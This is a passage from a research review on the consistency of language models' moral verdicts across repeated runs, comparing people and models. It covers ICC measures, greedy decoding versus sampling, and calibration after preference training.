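Writing out reasoning first often makes a model's verdicts less repeatable. In Ng and Kasneci's study, all 100 answers agreed in 59% of cases with a plain prompt, but in only 27% when the prompt named the country and told the model to think step by step. Naming the country may have contributed, but the drop fits the idea that different reasoning can lead to different verdicts. At temperature 1 in the kidney study, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 went against its usual choice about five times as often as DeepSeek V3, the same company's non-reasoning model.

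Whether reasoning models are more consistent than non-reasoning models seems to depend on the dilemma. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the work of Pfeffer and colleagues with four OpenAI models, several wordings and 100 runs of each. On Footbridge, the reasoning models gave the utilitarian answer 43% to 71% of the time when the prompt described the scenario, so 41% to 50% of pairs of runs would disagree about whether to give that answer. The non-reasoning models never gave it, except for GPT-4o-mini with one of the prompts. On the lever version, the reasoning models were more consistent, and their answers changed less when the wording changed.

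Madur's comparison of five recent models found that turning reasoning on made almost no difference to how consistent their verdicts were, but the comparison is too small to be conclusive. The models judged 10 scenarios in two wordings each. With reasoning on or off, every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for 9 or 10 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 each went from 10 to 9 when reasoning was on.

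Models' moral verdicts are less stable when their written reasoning shows them rechecking their conclusions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave reasoning models the same posts under three sets of instructions. When a model rechecked its conclusion under all three, the verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Different models tended to recheck on the same posts, so rechecking probably does not cause the instability, and hard cases more likely cause both.

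Models do not always write reasoning when their reasoning setting is on, which complicates comparisons between runs with the setting on and off. In Huang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort wrote no reasoning in 99.1% of its replies.

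## Putting human and model consistency on one scale

Suppose a respondent, human or model, chooses one kidney patient 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The modal share is 90%. Two answers would differ 18% of the time, three would all agree 73% of the time, and a hundred would almost never all agree. These figures all describe the same behavior, but published studies of people and models use different ones, so comparing their percentages directly can be very misleading.

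*Pairwise disagreement*, the chance that two answers from the same respondent to the same item differ, is the most useful common scale. If a respondent gives one of two verdicts with probability $p$, two answers can differ by being yes and then no, or no and then yes. Each has a probability of $p(1-p)$, so:

$$d = 2p(1-p)$$

With more than two possible verdicts, $d$ is one minus the sum of their squared probabilities. Asking every question twice measures $d$ directly, and asking more often makes the estimate more precise without pushing it up or down. The modal share and the unanimity rate, however, tend to fall as questions are repeated more often. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will have an average modal share of 75% after two answers, 62% after ten and 59% after eighteen.

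### Converting the published figures

With two possible verdicts, the chance that three runs all agree is:

$$p^3 + (1-p)^3 = 1 - 3p(1-p)$$

The share of items without a unanimous verdict is therefore $3p(1-p)$, and pairwise disagreement is two-thirds of that. The conversion also works for averages over many items, because both quantities are multiples of $p(1-p)$.

With more than two possible verdicts, three runs can give three different answers, so disagreement can be anywhere from two-thirds of the non-unanimous share to all of it. But *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* set aside only 40 of its 2,939 Reddit posts because of three-way splits, which can add at most half a percentage point to the two-thirds estimate. Disagreement for the four models therefore ranges from about 3% to 9%.

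Unanimity over a hundred runs is much harder to convert into a rate of pairwise disagreement. Ng and Kasneci found that all 100 answers agreed in 52.4% of their cases. The average pairwise disagreement would be about 1% if the remaining cases had all split 99 to 1, but 24% if they had all split 50 to 50.

Modal shares need more care. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, people's average modal share on the contested kidney pairs was about 86%, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Putting 0.86 straight into the formula gives 24%, which is too high because people differ. Imagine that half of a group always give the same answer and the other half toss a coin. The average modal share is 75%, for which the formula gives 37.5%, but the true average disagreement is 25%. Subtracting twice the variance corrects for this:

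$$\bar d = 2\bar m(1-\bar m) - 2\,\mathrm{SD}^2$$

Here $\bar m$ and SD are the mean and standard deviation of the modal share across people. With $\bar m = 0.86$ and SD = 0.14, the result is 0.241 − 0.039, or about 20%.

A second correction is needed because each person gave a limited number of answers. The formula in effect draws two of a person's $k$ answers at random and can draw the same answer twice. That happens one time in $k$, and an answer can't disagree with itself, so the result is too low. Multiplying by $k/(k-1)$ fixes this. Each person gave about 18 answers for each pair, so the factor is about 18/17. Applying both corrections to each contested pair separately gives 22%, 20% and 18%, an average of 20%. The three easy pairs give between 0.8% and 1.8%.

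The second correction is small for 18 answers but large for two. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, someone who reversed a verdict has a modal share of 50% on that dilemma, and everyone else has 100%. With 14% of verdicts reversed, the average modal share is 93%, which looks much steadier than the 86% for contested kidney pairs. Without the second correction, the disagreement would be only 7%. With two answers, the correction doubles this to 14%, which matches the reversal rate.

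The 14% figure does not count "neither", the midpoint of the scale, as a verdict. If "neither" counts as a third verdict, disagreement rises to about 25%, because another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Leaving out every pair of ratings that includes a "neither" gives about 16%, or slightly more because people who chose it both times also drop out of the total.

Some studies report only the average share of answers that went against a respondent's usual choice, without a standard deviation. If that share is $u$, pairwise disagreement is at least $u$ and at most about $2u(1-u)$. For the least consistent model in Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study, $u$ was 6.2%, so its pairwise disagreement was between 6% and 12%.

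| Respondents and items | Published figure | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| People, sacrificial dilemmas, a week apart | 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint | 14% |
| The same, with "neither" as a verdict | Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint | 25% |
| People, contested kidney pairs, over two weeks | Modal share of 86% to 88% | About 20% |
| People, easy kidney pairs, over two weeks | Modal share of 99.0% to 99.6% | About 1% |
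| Models, kidney pairs, 60 runs | 0.2% to 6.2% of answers against the usual choice | 0.2% to 12% |
| Models, everyday conflicts, three runs | Unanimous on 86.6% to 96.1% of posts | 3% to 9% |
| Models, moral dilemmas, days or weeks apart | Same answer 85.6% to 98.8% of the time | 1% to 14% |

The last row comes from Huang's repeated queries to three recent models.

### Whether models are steadier than people

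The models' lower disagreement rates in the table may reflect easier items rather than steadier judgment, because the studies of people and models did not use equally difficult items. Difficulty matters a lot: the same people had a disagreement rate of about 1% on easy kidney pairs and about 20% on contested ones. If 7% of a set of kidney pairs were contested and the rest easy, these people would average 2.6%, the same as GPT-4.1 on the Reddit posts. If 41% were contested, they would average 8.9%, like DeepSeek V3.

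Many of the Reddit posts were probably easy for the models, though it is unknown how contested they would be for people who judged them twice. The models blamed the other person in the quarrel in 55.6% of their original verdicts. Only 8.9% of these verdicts changed when the researchers edited or retold the posts, compared with 54.0% of the verdicts that blamed no one. Sacrificial dilemmas, by contrast, are hard by design, and the contested kidney pairs were meant to divide people.

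In a rough comparison on the footbridge dilemma alone, some models are more consistent than people and others are much less so. About 10% of people reversed their verdict within a week. Two runs of the same model gave opposite verdicts 0% of the time for GPT-4o, about 17% for o1-mini, and 41% to 50% for the reasoning models in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*

The answer format also affects measured consistency, because a model choosing among five verdicts can change its answer without changing whether it finds the narrator at fault. When edits changed GPT-4.1's verdict, 72% of the changes were of this kind, such as from "the other person is at fault" to "no one is at fault". For Qwen2.5 the figure was only 22%. If reruns change verdicts in the same proportions, counting only changes in whether the narrator was at fault would lower GPT-4.1's rate of disagreement with itself from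 2.6% to 0.7%, and Qwen2.5's from 6.5% to 5.1%.

People also didn't get exactly the same question twice, because the researchers changed names or the order of the information. Studies of models often resend identical text, which makes consistency easier. Even trivial edits to the Reddit posts changed more of GPT-4.1's verdicts than reruns did.

Changing the instructions had a bigger effect. On 100 unedited posts, 22.5% of the models' verdicts changed when the researchers moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, and 22.8% changed when they asked for the explanation before the verdict. These rates would probably be lower for typical posts, because the sample had as many posts with shared blame or no blame as posts with one guilty party.

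The delay between people's answers makes them look less steady, though remembering their earlier answers makes them look steadier. The averages also hide large differences between people, some of whom were perfectly consistent even on contested kidney pairs. Models may be steadier than people on comparable items, but the evidence so far doesn't establish this.

### Why correlations need respondents who differ

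Many studies report a correlation or an *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of variance in scores that lies between respondents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated answers from the same respondent. If an answer is yes or no, scored 1 or 0, its variance is half the chance that two such answers differ. The formula then becomes:

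$$\mathrm{ICC} = 1 - \frac{d}{D}$$

$D$ is the chance that two respondents give different answers. The ICC is high when respondents contradict themselves much less often than they contradict each other.

On the most evenly divided kidney pair, $d$ is about 20% and $D$ about 50%, so the ICC is about 0.59. On the easy pairs, the ICC is close to zero even though people almost never contradicted themselves, because they almost never contradicted each other either. So the pairs with the most consistent answers have the lowest ICCs. Correlations between two sessions have the same problem, as in the Transplant dilemma.

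The ICC is undefined for one model answering one item, because $D$ requires a second respondent. Treating each run as a separate respondent leaves no $d$, because each respondent then has only one answer. Grouping the runs into imaginary respondents with several answers each makes the expected $d$ equal to $D$, so the ICC is about zero whether the answer is yes in 60% of runs or 99%. If the answer is yes in every run, the formula divides zero by zero.

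A researcher who wants an ICC for a model must vary something besides the run, such as the model, the item or the persona. The ICC then depends on the size of those differences as well as on how much the answers change between runs. Pairwise disagreement needs only repeated answers from one respondent to one item.

### Repeated personas and repeated questions

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) used personas based on real Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about change at work, their engagement and their performance. The researchers gave the models facts about each employee, such as age, education, role and length of service, but not the employee's answers. Each model then filled in the questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 personas. For each model, the researchers calculated an ICC for each scale of the questionnaire and averaged the results. The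 averages ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three other models, with a median of 0.87.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that 23 of 31 models reached or exceeded a human reference of 0.78. They conclude that most models are at least as reliable as a real respondent who takes the survey again. (Their detailed results list only 30 models, 22 of them at or above 0.78, because gpt-oss-120b had fewer than ten personas with complete repeats.)

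The human reference figure of 0.78 is too poorly documented to support this conclusion. It can't come from the Lithuanian employees, who answered only once, in the spring of 2020. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe it as a pooled figure from published human retests but cite no source, so readers can't check which questionnaires it covers or how long people waited between tests. The questions are also about work, so even a well-documented figure would be weak evidence about moral verdicts.

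The two ICCs are also hard to compare because lasting differences between people come from the people themselves, while differences between personas come from facts the model rereads on every run. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė looked closely at one item, "I don't like changes", and found that the models' answers depended heavily on a single fact in the profile, how relevant the employee had said the changes at work were to them. The average correlation with this fact was −0.72, compared with −0.14 among the real employees. The models' answers had almost no correlation (0.05 on average) with those of the employees they were imitating. An ICC of this kind therefore mostly measures whether a model interprets the same profile the same way each time.

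The same item shows how much the ICC depends on the spread between respondents. Averaged over the models, answers for one persona had a standard deviation of 0.21 points between runs, and the personas' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.55, which gives an ICC of about 0.87. If the personas had varied as much as the real employees, whose answers had a standard deviation of 0.83, the same noise between runs would have given an ICC of about 0.94.

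GPT-5.4-mini chose 2 on the five-point scale in 552 of its 560 answers to this item, so two answers for the same persona differed less than 3% of the time. Yet its average ICC was only 0.67, one of the lowest in the study, probably because changing the persona barely affected its answers, which left little variance between respondents.

Averages over many questions can also be much more stable than single answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires at temperature 1, one item per request. Three items, all from anxiety questionnaires, appeared twice with identical prompts. The answers matched exactly in 70.5% of the 139 valid pairs, so pairwise disagreement was 29.5%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the items, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.55.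 They also found 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires with the same response scale. When they averaged each model's answers over these items, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.915.

The 70.5% for the anxiety items isn't directly comparable to the 51% of ratings that people repeated exactly in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, because the anxiety items had four possible answers and the dilemmas had seven. Completely random answers would match 25% of the time on the anxiety items and 14% on the dilemmas. The anxiety items also have no moral content, and questions about human symptoms may be unusually hard for a language model to answer consistently.

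### A matched experiment

A fair experiment would give people and models the same items, in the same format and on the same schedule. Kidney pairs would work well because they are easy to produce in large numbers and to adjust for difficulty. A separate group of people could first answer every pair once. The researchers would then sort the pairs by how much this group agreed, for instance into more than 95%, 75% to 95%, and less than 75% agreement. Sorting them by the main participants' own consistency would be circular, because a pair would count as difficult whenever those participants answered it inconsistently.

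This sorting is imperfect because a person can be certain about a choice that divides the public, and a model may have difficulty with a choice that people find easy. The researchers should therefore publish the disagreement for every pair as well as for each level of difficulty.

People and models would both choose between the two patients or select "can't decide". This third option would avoid the ambiguity of a scale's midpoint and spare undecided people from having to pick at random. The researchers would count models' refusals separately. Either both groups would explain their choices or neither would. The researchers would also change the order of the patients and their features between repetitions, in the same way for both groups.

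Each pair could appear twice a day on five days spread over two weeks. The ten answers to a pair can be compared in 45 ways, 5 within the same day and 40 between different days. Reporting these two groups separately would distinguish momentary inconsistency from moods, learning and changes of mind. Each model would answer on the same days, with a new conversation for every question, and the researchers would record its exact version and settings. If the model and its settings stayed the same, it should disagree with itself about as often within days as between them. A difference could reveal an unannounced update.

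A second set of model runs could keep the day's earlier questions and answers in the conversation. To limit how much memory affects people's second answer of the day, the researchers would need to put plenty of other pairs between the two answers. They could also ask participants at the end which pairs they had recognized.

Excluding participants could also bias the comparison. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded 135 people over the first two sessions for failing attention checks. This is sensible for studying considered judgments, but the remaining participants were probably more consistent than a typical group. Discarding a model's refusals and unreadable replies could have a similar effect. Comparing results with and without these exclusions would show how much they matter.

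The experiment would need about 630 independent pairs of answers in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a disagreement rate of 14% from one of 9% at the usual 5% significance level. In practice it would need more, because answers from the same person or about the same kidney pair are correlated. For models, the researchers should spread the runs over many dilemmas, since thousands of runs on one dilemma would give no information about the others.

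The results should show how often each person's and each model's repeated verdicts disagreed at each level of difficulty, with people and models ranked together. A model could be steadier than 80% of people on contested pairs but no different from most people on easy ones. Repeating the comparison with only the answers from a single day would show whether people were still less steady than the models over such a short time.

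## The arguments that greedy decoding removes or hides instability

With greedy decoding, every model in such an experiment would have zero pairwise disagreement, provided the computation behind its scores repeats exactly. No group of people is likely to match that. Some researchers would accept the zero as a measure of reliability, because the model does give the same verdict every time. Others would object that the zero comes from the decoding method, and that repeating a verdict that scores only slightly above the alternatives doesn't widen the margin.

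### The case that it removes instability

A model's weights determine its scores, and sampling noise appears only if someone chooses to pick answers at random from those scores. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the same model can often run with or without random sampling. On this view, the noise is an engineering choice rather than a trait of the model. If a company always decodes greedily, its users get the same verdict each time they ask the same question, and the 43% chance of No in the earlier Yes-or-No example never affects them.

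Researchers often choose greedy decoding for similar reasons. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) altered models' internal computations to improve their cultural knowledge, and used greedy decoding so that random sampling could not obscure the effect. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Stochastic CHAOS* that the company Thinking Machines Lab treats even the variation that remains at temperature zero as a bug to fix, and they disagree with this view.

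Another argument concerns fairness. Two people who bring identical facts to the same system have a reasonable complaint if it clears one and blames the other because of a random number. Few people would accept a judge who drew lots between two verdicts, even if both were defensible.

Finally, the top verdict is a sensible reading of what the model favors, because for a one-token reply it is the verdict that sampled runs would give most often. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this in longer replies by checking whether greedy decoding missed a solution to which the model assigned a higher probability. It did not on a puzzle about trains. The log-probability of one OpenAI model's greedy answer was −32.84, against −52.63 for the correct solution, which makes the greedy answer about 400 million times as probable. But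 this was one puzzle, and the researchers wrote the correct solution in their own words, which may have lowered its probability because unfamiliar wording makes a text less probable whatever answer it contains.

### Close calls that look settled

The case for hiding starts from the *margin*, the difference between the scores of the two leading verdicts. If the margin is $m$, the softmax formula gives the leading verdict this probability:

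$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

Compare a dilemma with a margin of 0.1 and another with a margin of 3:

| Temperature | Leading verdict, margin 0.1 | Two runs disagree | Leading verdict, margin 3 | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 49.9% | 95.3% | 9.0% |
| 0.4 | 56.2% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 39.3% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

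At temperature 1, a few dozen runs would easily tell the two dilemmas apart. At temperature zero, a million runs would not.

The difference still matters, because a trivial change to the input can reverse only the first verdict. Suppose adding a remark about the weather lowers both margins by 0.2. The second margin is still 2.8, so that verdict stays the same. The first becomes −0.1, so greedy decoding now gives everyone the opposite verdict. With sampling at temperature 1, the originally leading verdict would only fall from 52.5% to 47.5% of answers. Greedy decoding therefore removes the variation between identical queries, but on close calls it can turn a tiny shift in the scores into a complete reversal.

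One of the Reddit posts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* was probably a close call. The narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine often gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models found no one at fault. The researchers then replaced the closing question, which asked whether the narrator was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator, although the new sentence added no facts about the quarrel. Across 11 edited versions and four models, the verdict on this post changed in 26 of 44 cases. The models ran at temperature 0.4, so some of the changes may be due to chance. But a user of a greedy system would have had no sign that this verdict was less stable than the others.

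Lin makes the related point that testing a model at temperature zero leaves two other sources of error unexamined, namely the wording of the prompt and changes in the model's settings or version.

Joshi and colleagues go furthest, arguing that a language model defines a distribution over possible replies, so reducing it to one reply per prompt conceals what kind of system it is. They also give an example in which greedy decoding isn't even repeatable. A model continuing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on what other users' requests the computer is processing, are enough to change which word the model picks. Measured flip rates at temperature zero will show how much such near-ties matter for moral verdicts.

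Their position is milder than the claim in their subtitle that deterministic inference "kills". They accept that exact repeatability is very valuable for debugging and some audits, but by default they want *distributional reproducibility*, meaning that each outcome keeps the same frequency whenever someone repeats the whole set of runs. A model that gives a particular verdict in 52.5% of runs both this week and next meets this standard, even though any two of its runs disagree about half the time.

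They also warn that greedy tests miss rare outputs. With a margin of 3, the less likely verdict appears in about one sampled run in 21, which would mean about 47,000 times among a million users. This is a serious problem if a company tests greedily and then deploys the model with sampling. Published studies can also mix the two methods. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) decoded six models greedily for reproducibility but ran two reasoning models at their developers' suggested temperatures of 1.0 and 0.6. If the deployed system is greedy too, the warning no longer applies, because users never see the rare outputs. Trivial edits are still a problem, so the removal argument is convincing about whether two users with the same prompt will get the same verdict, but not about how secure that verdict is.

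### When the greedy verdict is not the likeliest one

The argument that greedy decoding removes instability is also harder to defend when a model reasons before giving its verdict. In the earlier example with the opening word "Saving", greedy decoding always gave Yes because the most likely opening (40%) led to Yes. The other two openings (30% each) led to No, so Yes was the minority verdict.

Lowering the temperature moves the model from one majority to the other. If only the opening is uncertain, the probability of Yes is:

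$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{0.4^{1/T}}{0.4^{1/T} + 2 \times 0.3^{1/T}}$$

This gives 40% at temperature 1, 47% at 0.5, 61% at 0.25 and 90% at 0.1. The majority changes at a temperature of about 0.41.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that greedy decoding can miss the most probable text overall, because a very probable continuation may come after a less probable word. A better search would not help in this example, though. If each opening continues in only one way, the most probable single text ends in Yes. No is the more probable verdict only when the probabilities of all the texts with the same verdict are added together.

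Something similar happened in the study by Bigelow and colleagues, where GPT-3.5 named the wrong actress. At the first token of the greedy text, the model was about 40% confident in its leading answer. By the last token, it was close to 100% confident in a different, incorrect answer.

A follow-up suggests that such forks are real but that most words matter little. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer 100 multiple-choice questions and generated 200 continuations from each alternative at each step of the models' greedy reasoning. The earlier study had used only 30, so sampling error alone could move an estimate near 50% by about nine percentage points. With 200, most of the apparent jumps between neighboring steps disappeared, but a few sharp ones remained. Greedy text is therefore unlikely to drift away from the majority answer through many small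 accidents, but one sharp fork near the beginning can lead it to a different answer. The questions tested knowledge, not moral judgment, so the results don't show how often this happens with moral dilemmas.

### What a near-even probability expresses

Defenders of greedy decoding can reply that a probability of 52.5% may not reflect moral doubt. If the model is only splitting probability between two phrasings, hiding this from users does no harm.

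Uncertainty about wording can look like uncertainty about the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sample many replies, have another model reduce each to a short answer, and count the replies by meaning. Suppose a model judging a dilemma replies "Wrong" 30% of the time, "It's wrong" 25% and "Acceptable" 45%. Greedy decoding would give "Acceptable", the most probable reply, even though 55% of the replies mean the opposite.

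Studies with one-letter answers can make a similar correction. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) adds the probabilities of different spellings of the same letter, presents the two actions in both orders, and averages the results. This is sensible, but the average can mislead if read alone. A model that picks option A 90% of the time, whichever action A stands for, averages 50% for each action, which looks like moral uncertainty but may only reflect a strong bias toward the letter A.

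After accounting for wording and order, a researcher can check whether the remaining close calls are the ones that people find hard. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* classes a dilemma as ambiguous, for people or for a model, if the rule-breaking action gets between 40% and 60% support. It reports that Claude 3 Haiku's hesitation resembled people's, while some other models' indecision came from "probabilistic uncertainty rather than genuine ambiguity". This check is indirect, because a group of people can split evenly without any of them hesitating.

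*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes a stricter line and treats any verdict with a probability near 0.5 as effectively a coin flip, which nobody can explain on moral grounds. It measures *decisiveness* by asking about a scenario at several levels of escalation:

$$D = 1 - \frac{4}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p_j(1-p_j)$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of one of the two verdicts at level $j$, and $J$ is the number of levels. At a single level, $D$ equals one minus twice the pairwise disagreement. At temperature 1, it is almost 0 for a margin of 0.1 and 0.82 for a margin of 3. A model whose verdict is always yes at low levels and always no at high ones scores 1, because changing a verdict when the stakes change is not indecision. Reading a low score as a coin flip seems too strong, since a person torn between two duties may also be unpredictable and may have excellent reasons for being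 torn. Greedy decoding would give every model a score of 1, so the measure only works with sampling or with access to the probabilities.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) instead compares models with the public. It prompts a model once for each human judgment of a dilemma, then measures the gap between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the human share. A greedy model gives the same verdict every time, so if 60% of people find an action acceptable, the model misses the human share by at least 40 percentage points. A sampled model could match it exactly, but a match would show that the model reproduces disagreement between people, which is different from being uncertain.

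### Calibration after preference training

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right, so answers assigned 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so the evidence on calibration comes mostly from factual questions.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that neither next-token training nor preference training requires this match. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why it often appears anyway in base models, which have learned only to predict text. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the gap. This works only if the model can predict its answer before it starts writing. In their experiments, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably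 so when they reasoned step by step.

Later training makes models' probabilities much less accurate. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with the versions that developers had trained to follow instructions, usually using human preferences. Average accuracy on a general knowledge test rose from 68% to 73%, but the average gap between the models' probabilities and how often their answers were right grew from 6 to 22 percentage points. For a small Gemma 3 model, the gap grew from 6 to 42 points.

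The way developers score models may partly explain this. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

Another cause, preference training, applies more directly to moral verdicts. It trains a model on pairs of replies, labeled to show which one people preferred. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes how this typically pushes the probability of the preferred reply above the share of people who prefer it, an effect known as *preference collapse*. If 60% of raters favor "acceptable", a model that reproduced their split would have a margin of about 0.4. If training raises the probability of "acceptable" to 95%, the margin becomes about 3. A large margin may therefore come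 from a question on which the raters were fairly divided.

This is a problem for both sides. The greedy verdict may still be the one most raters preferred, but sampling doesn't restore the disagreement that training removed. Even in the full distribution that critics want to see, many close calls would already look settled.

### Whether the probabilities match the written answer

Even a calibrated probability would be of little use if the model then wrote something else. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the most probable first token was a poor guide to what instruction-tuned models wrote, and questioned its use especially on sensitive topics, where models often refuse. In *Look at the Text* (2024), a Gemma model scored 30.2% on a knowledge test when researchers took its answers from the first token and 50.8% when they took them from the text it wrote. A Mistral model scored almost the same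 with both methods, at 53.2% and 53.6%.

The mismatch arises partly because a conversational reply may begin with "Sure" or "Certainly". It can be very small when the format is strict, as in Contreras's questionnaire.

A strict format can also create a verdict that the model would seldom give. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* points out that the probabilities of the permitted answers may add up to less than 100%, with the rest going to other text. If Yes has 20% and No has 15%, rescaling them to total 100% raises Yes to 57%. Without the strict format, the model would write something else 65% of the time, perhaps that it can't choose.

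Readers of free-text replies also have trouble telling whether a reply commits to a verdict. When Huang checked how a person and a Claude Opus model classified other models' replies to moral dilemmas, the two agreed on the direction of all 91 verdicts that both considered committed. Their disagreements were about whether a reply had committed to a verdict.

Asking a model how confident it is does not reveal the instability that greedy decoding hides. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), the model several times rated its confidence at 8 after replying to a trolley problem without choosing an action.

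When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability it gives its final verdict is almost meaningless as a measure of doubt. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 replies per question from three Qwen3 models, using commonsense questions and questions about whether a message was safe. In 95% to almost 100% of replies, the models gave their final answer a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was right. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. The models switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases and were again nearly certain of it. The researchers conclude that the final token only extracts the reasoning's conclusion.

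A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a margin of 4.6, so in the example with three openings, every run could show a margin well above 3 even though the runs split 60 to 40.

### A wavering person's only recorded answer

Critics think greedy decoding can make a near-even split between a model's verdicts look like a settled view. When the verdict is one word, greedy decoding always records the most probable one. This is roughly like asking a wavering person the same yes-or-no question a thousand times and reporting only the most frequent answer. A survey that asked the person once would also hide the wavering, but its result would depend partly on chance. Someone who would say yes 52.5% of the time would say no in nearly half of such surveys. In the terms used for the kidney studies, greedy decoding reports the most frequent verdict without the modal share.

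A model that reasons before giving a verdict compares less favorably with people. Bigelow and colleagues remark that a person telling a story who says "hole" by mistake instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit, whereas a language model might. Greedy decoding would repeat the same early word choice on every run.

Many people said they were torn in the kidney experiments that gave them that option. Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely did, and warned that this may convey more confidence than human decision-makers express. Greedy decoding can make indecision even rarer. If a model gives one patient a 36% probability, the other 34% and "can't decide" 30%, it will express indecision in about 30% of sampled runs but in no greedy runs.

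The best answer to the charge that greedy decoding hides instability is that a decision can be settled even when the opinion behind it isn't. A transplant committee torn between two patients still has to choose one, and it may reasonably adopt a rule so that later patients in the same position get the same treatment. Greedy decoding provides this kind of consistency with little computation. But a committee can also record that the vote was five to four. Similarly, the operator of a greedy system could sample the same prompt 100 times and tell a user who reads "acceptable" that, for example, 48 of those runs ended in "wrong".

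## What tests at temperature zero show

Some models still contradict themselves at temperature zero, so that setting doesn't make them as consistent as a committee following a fixed rule. Published tests more often check whether a model repeats its temperature-zero answers than whether those answers match the ones it gives at higher temperatures, and the most detailed tests don't use moral questions.

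### Grading answers and refusing requests

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two replies by other models is better. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how consistently GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini did this on 29 questions, from coding to roleplay. Both replies were usually good, so the choices were close. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at zero. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's most common one for that pair. At temperature zero, it fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Judges look slightly steadier over ten trials than over 50, but this effect is too small to explain GPT-4o-mini's improvement.

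At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini gave conflicting verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions. If those seven account for the whole average flip rate of 7.9%, about a third of the verdicts on them went against the majority. Yagubyan suspects that rounding and batching on OpenAI's servers caused the conflicts. The order of the two replies could also be responsible, because the main test shuffled it and Yagubyan doesn't report keeping it fixed at zero. A judge that always chose the first reply would have a flip rate of about 38% over ten shuffled trials, close to the rate on those seven questions. If reply order did cause the conflicts, the model was responding to different prompts, and the test shows little about how it handles identical ones.

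Only two of the questions were about ethics. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini never flipped on either, while GPT-4.1-mini had flip rates of 16% and 38%. Even on these, the judge compared pieces of writing rather than deciding what anyone should do.

Refusing a harmful request is closer to a moral decision. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply's label matched the most common of the five labels 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the single reply was itself one of the five.

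Each of these percentages uses the most common label at its own temperature. The 98.7% therefore shows that greedy replies agree with each other, but not whether they agree with the model's usual reply at temperature 1. A model that refuses a request in all five greedy runs but in only two of the five runs at temperature 1 scores 100% at temperature zero, even though its greedy answer is the minority answer among sampled runs. Larsen has published the data, so other researchers could compare the most common labels at the two temperatures for each request.

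Even at temperature zero, replies to the same request sometimes received different labels for all four models, from 4.9% of requests for Gemma 3 12B to 12.0% for Qwen 3 8B. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. Some of the variation at zero came from the model that assigned the labels, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies at zero to each of 154 requests, but the labels still differed for 9 of them. If the labeler was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it caused about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 cases of conflicting labels at zero. This estimate is rough, but the same problem can affect any study that uses a model to extract moral verdicts from free text.

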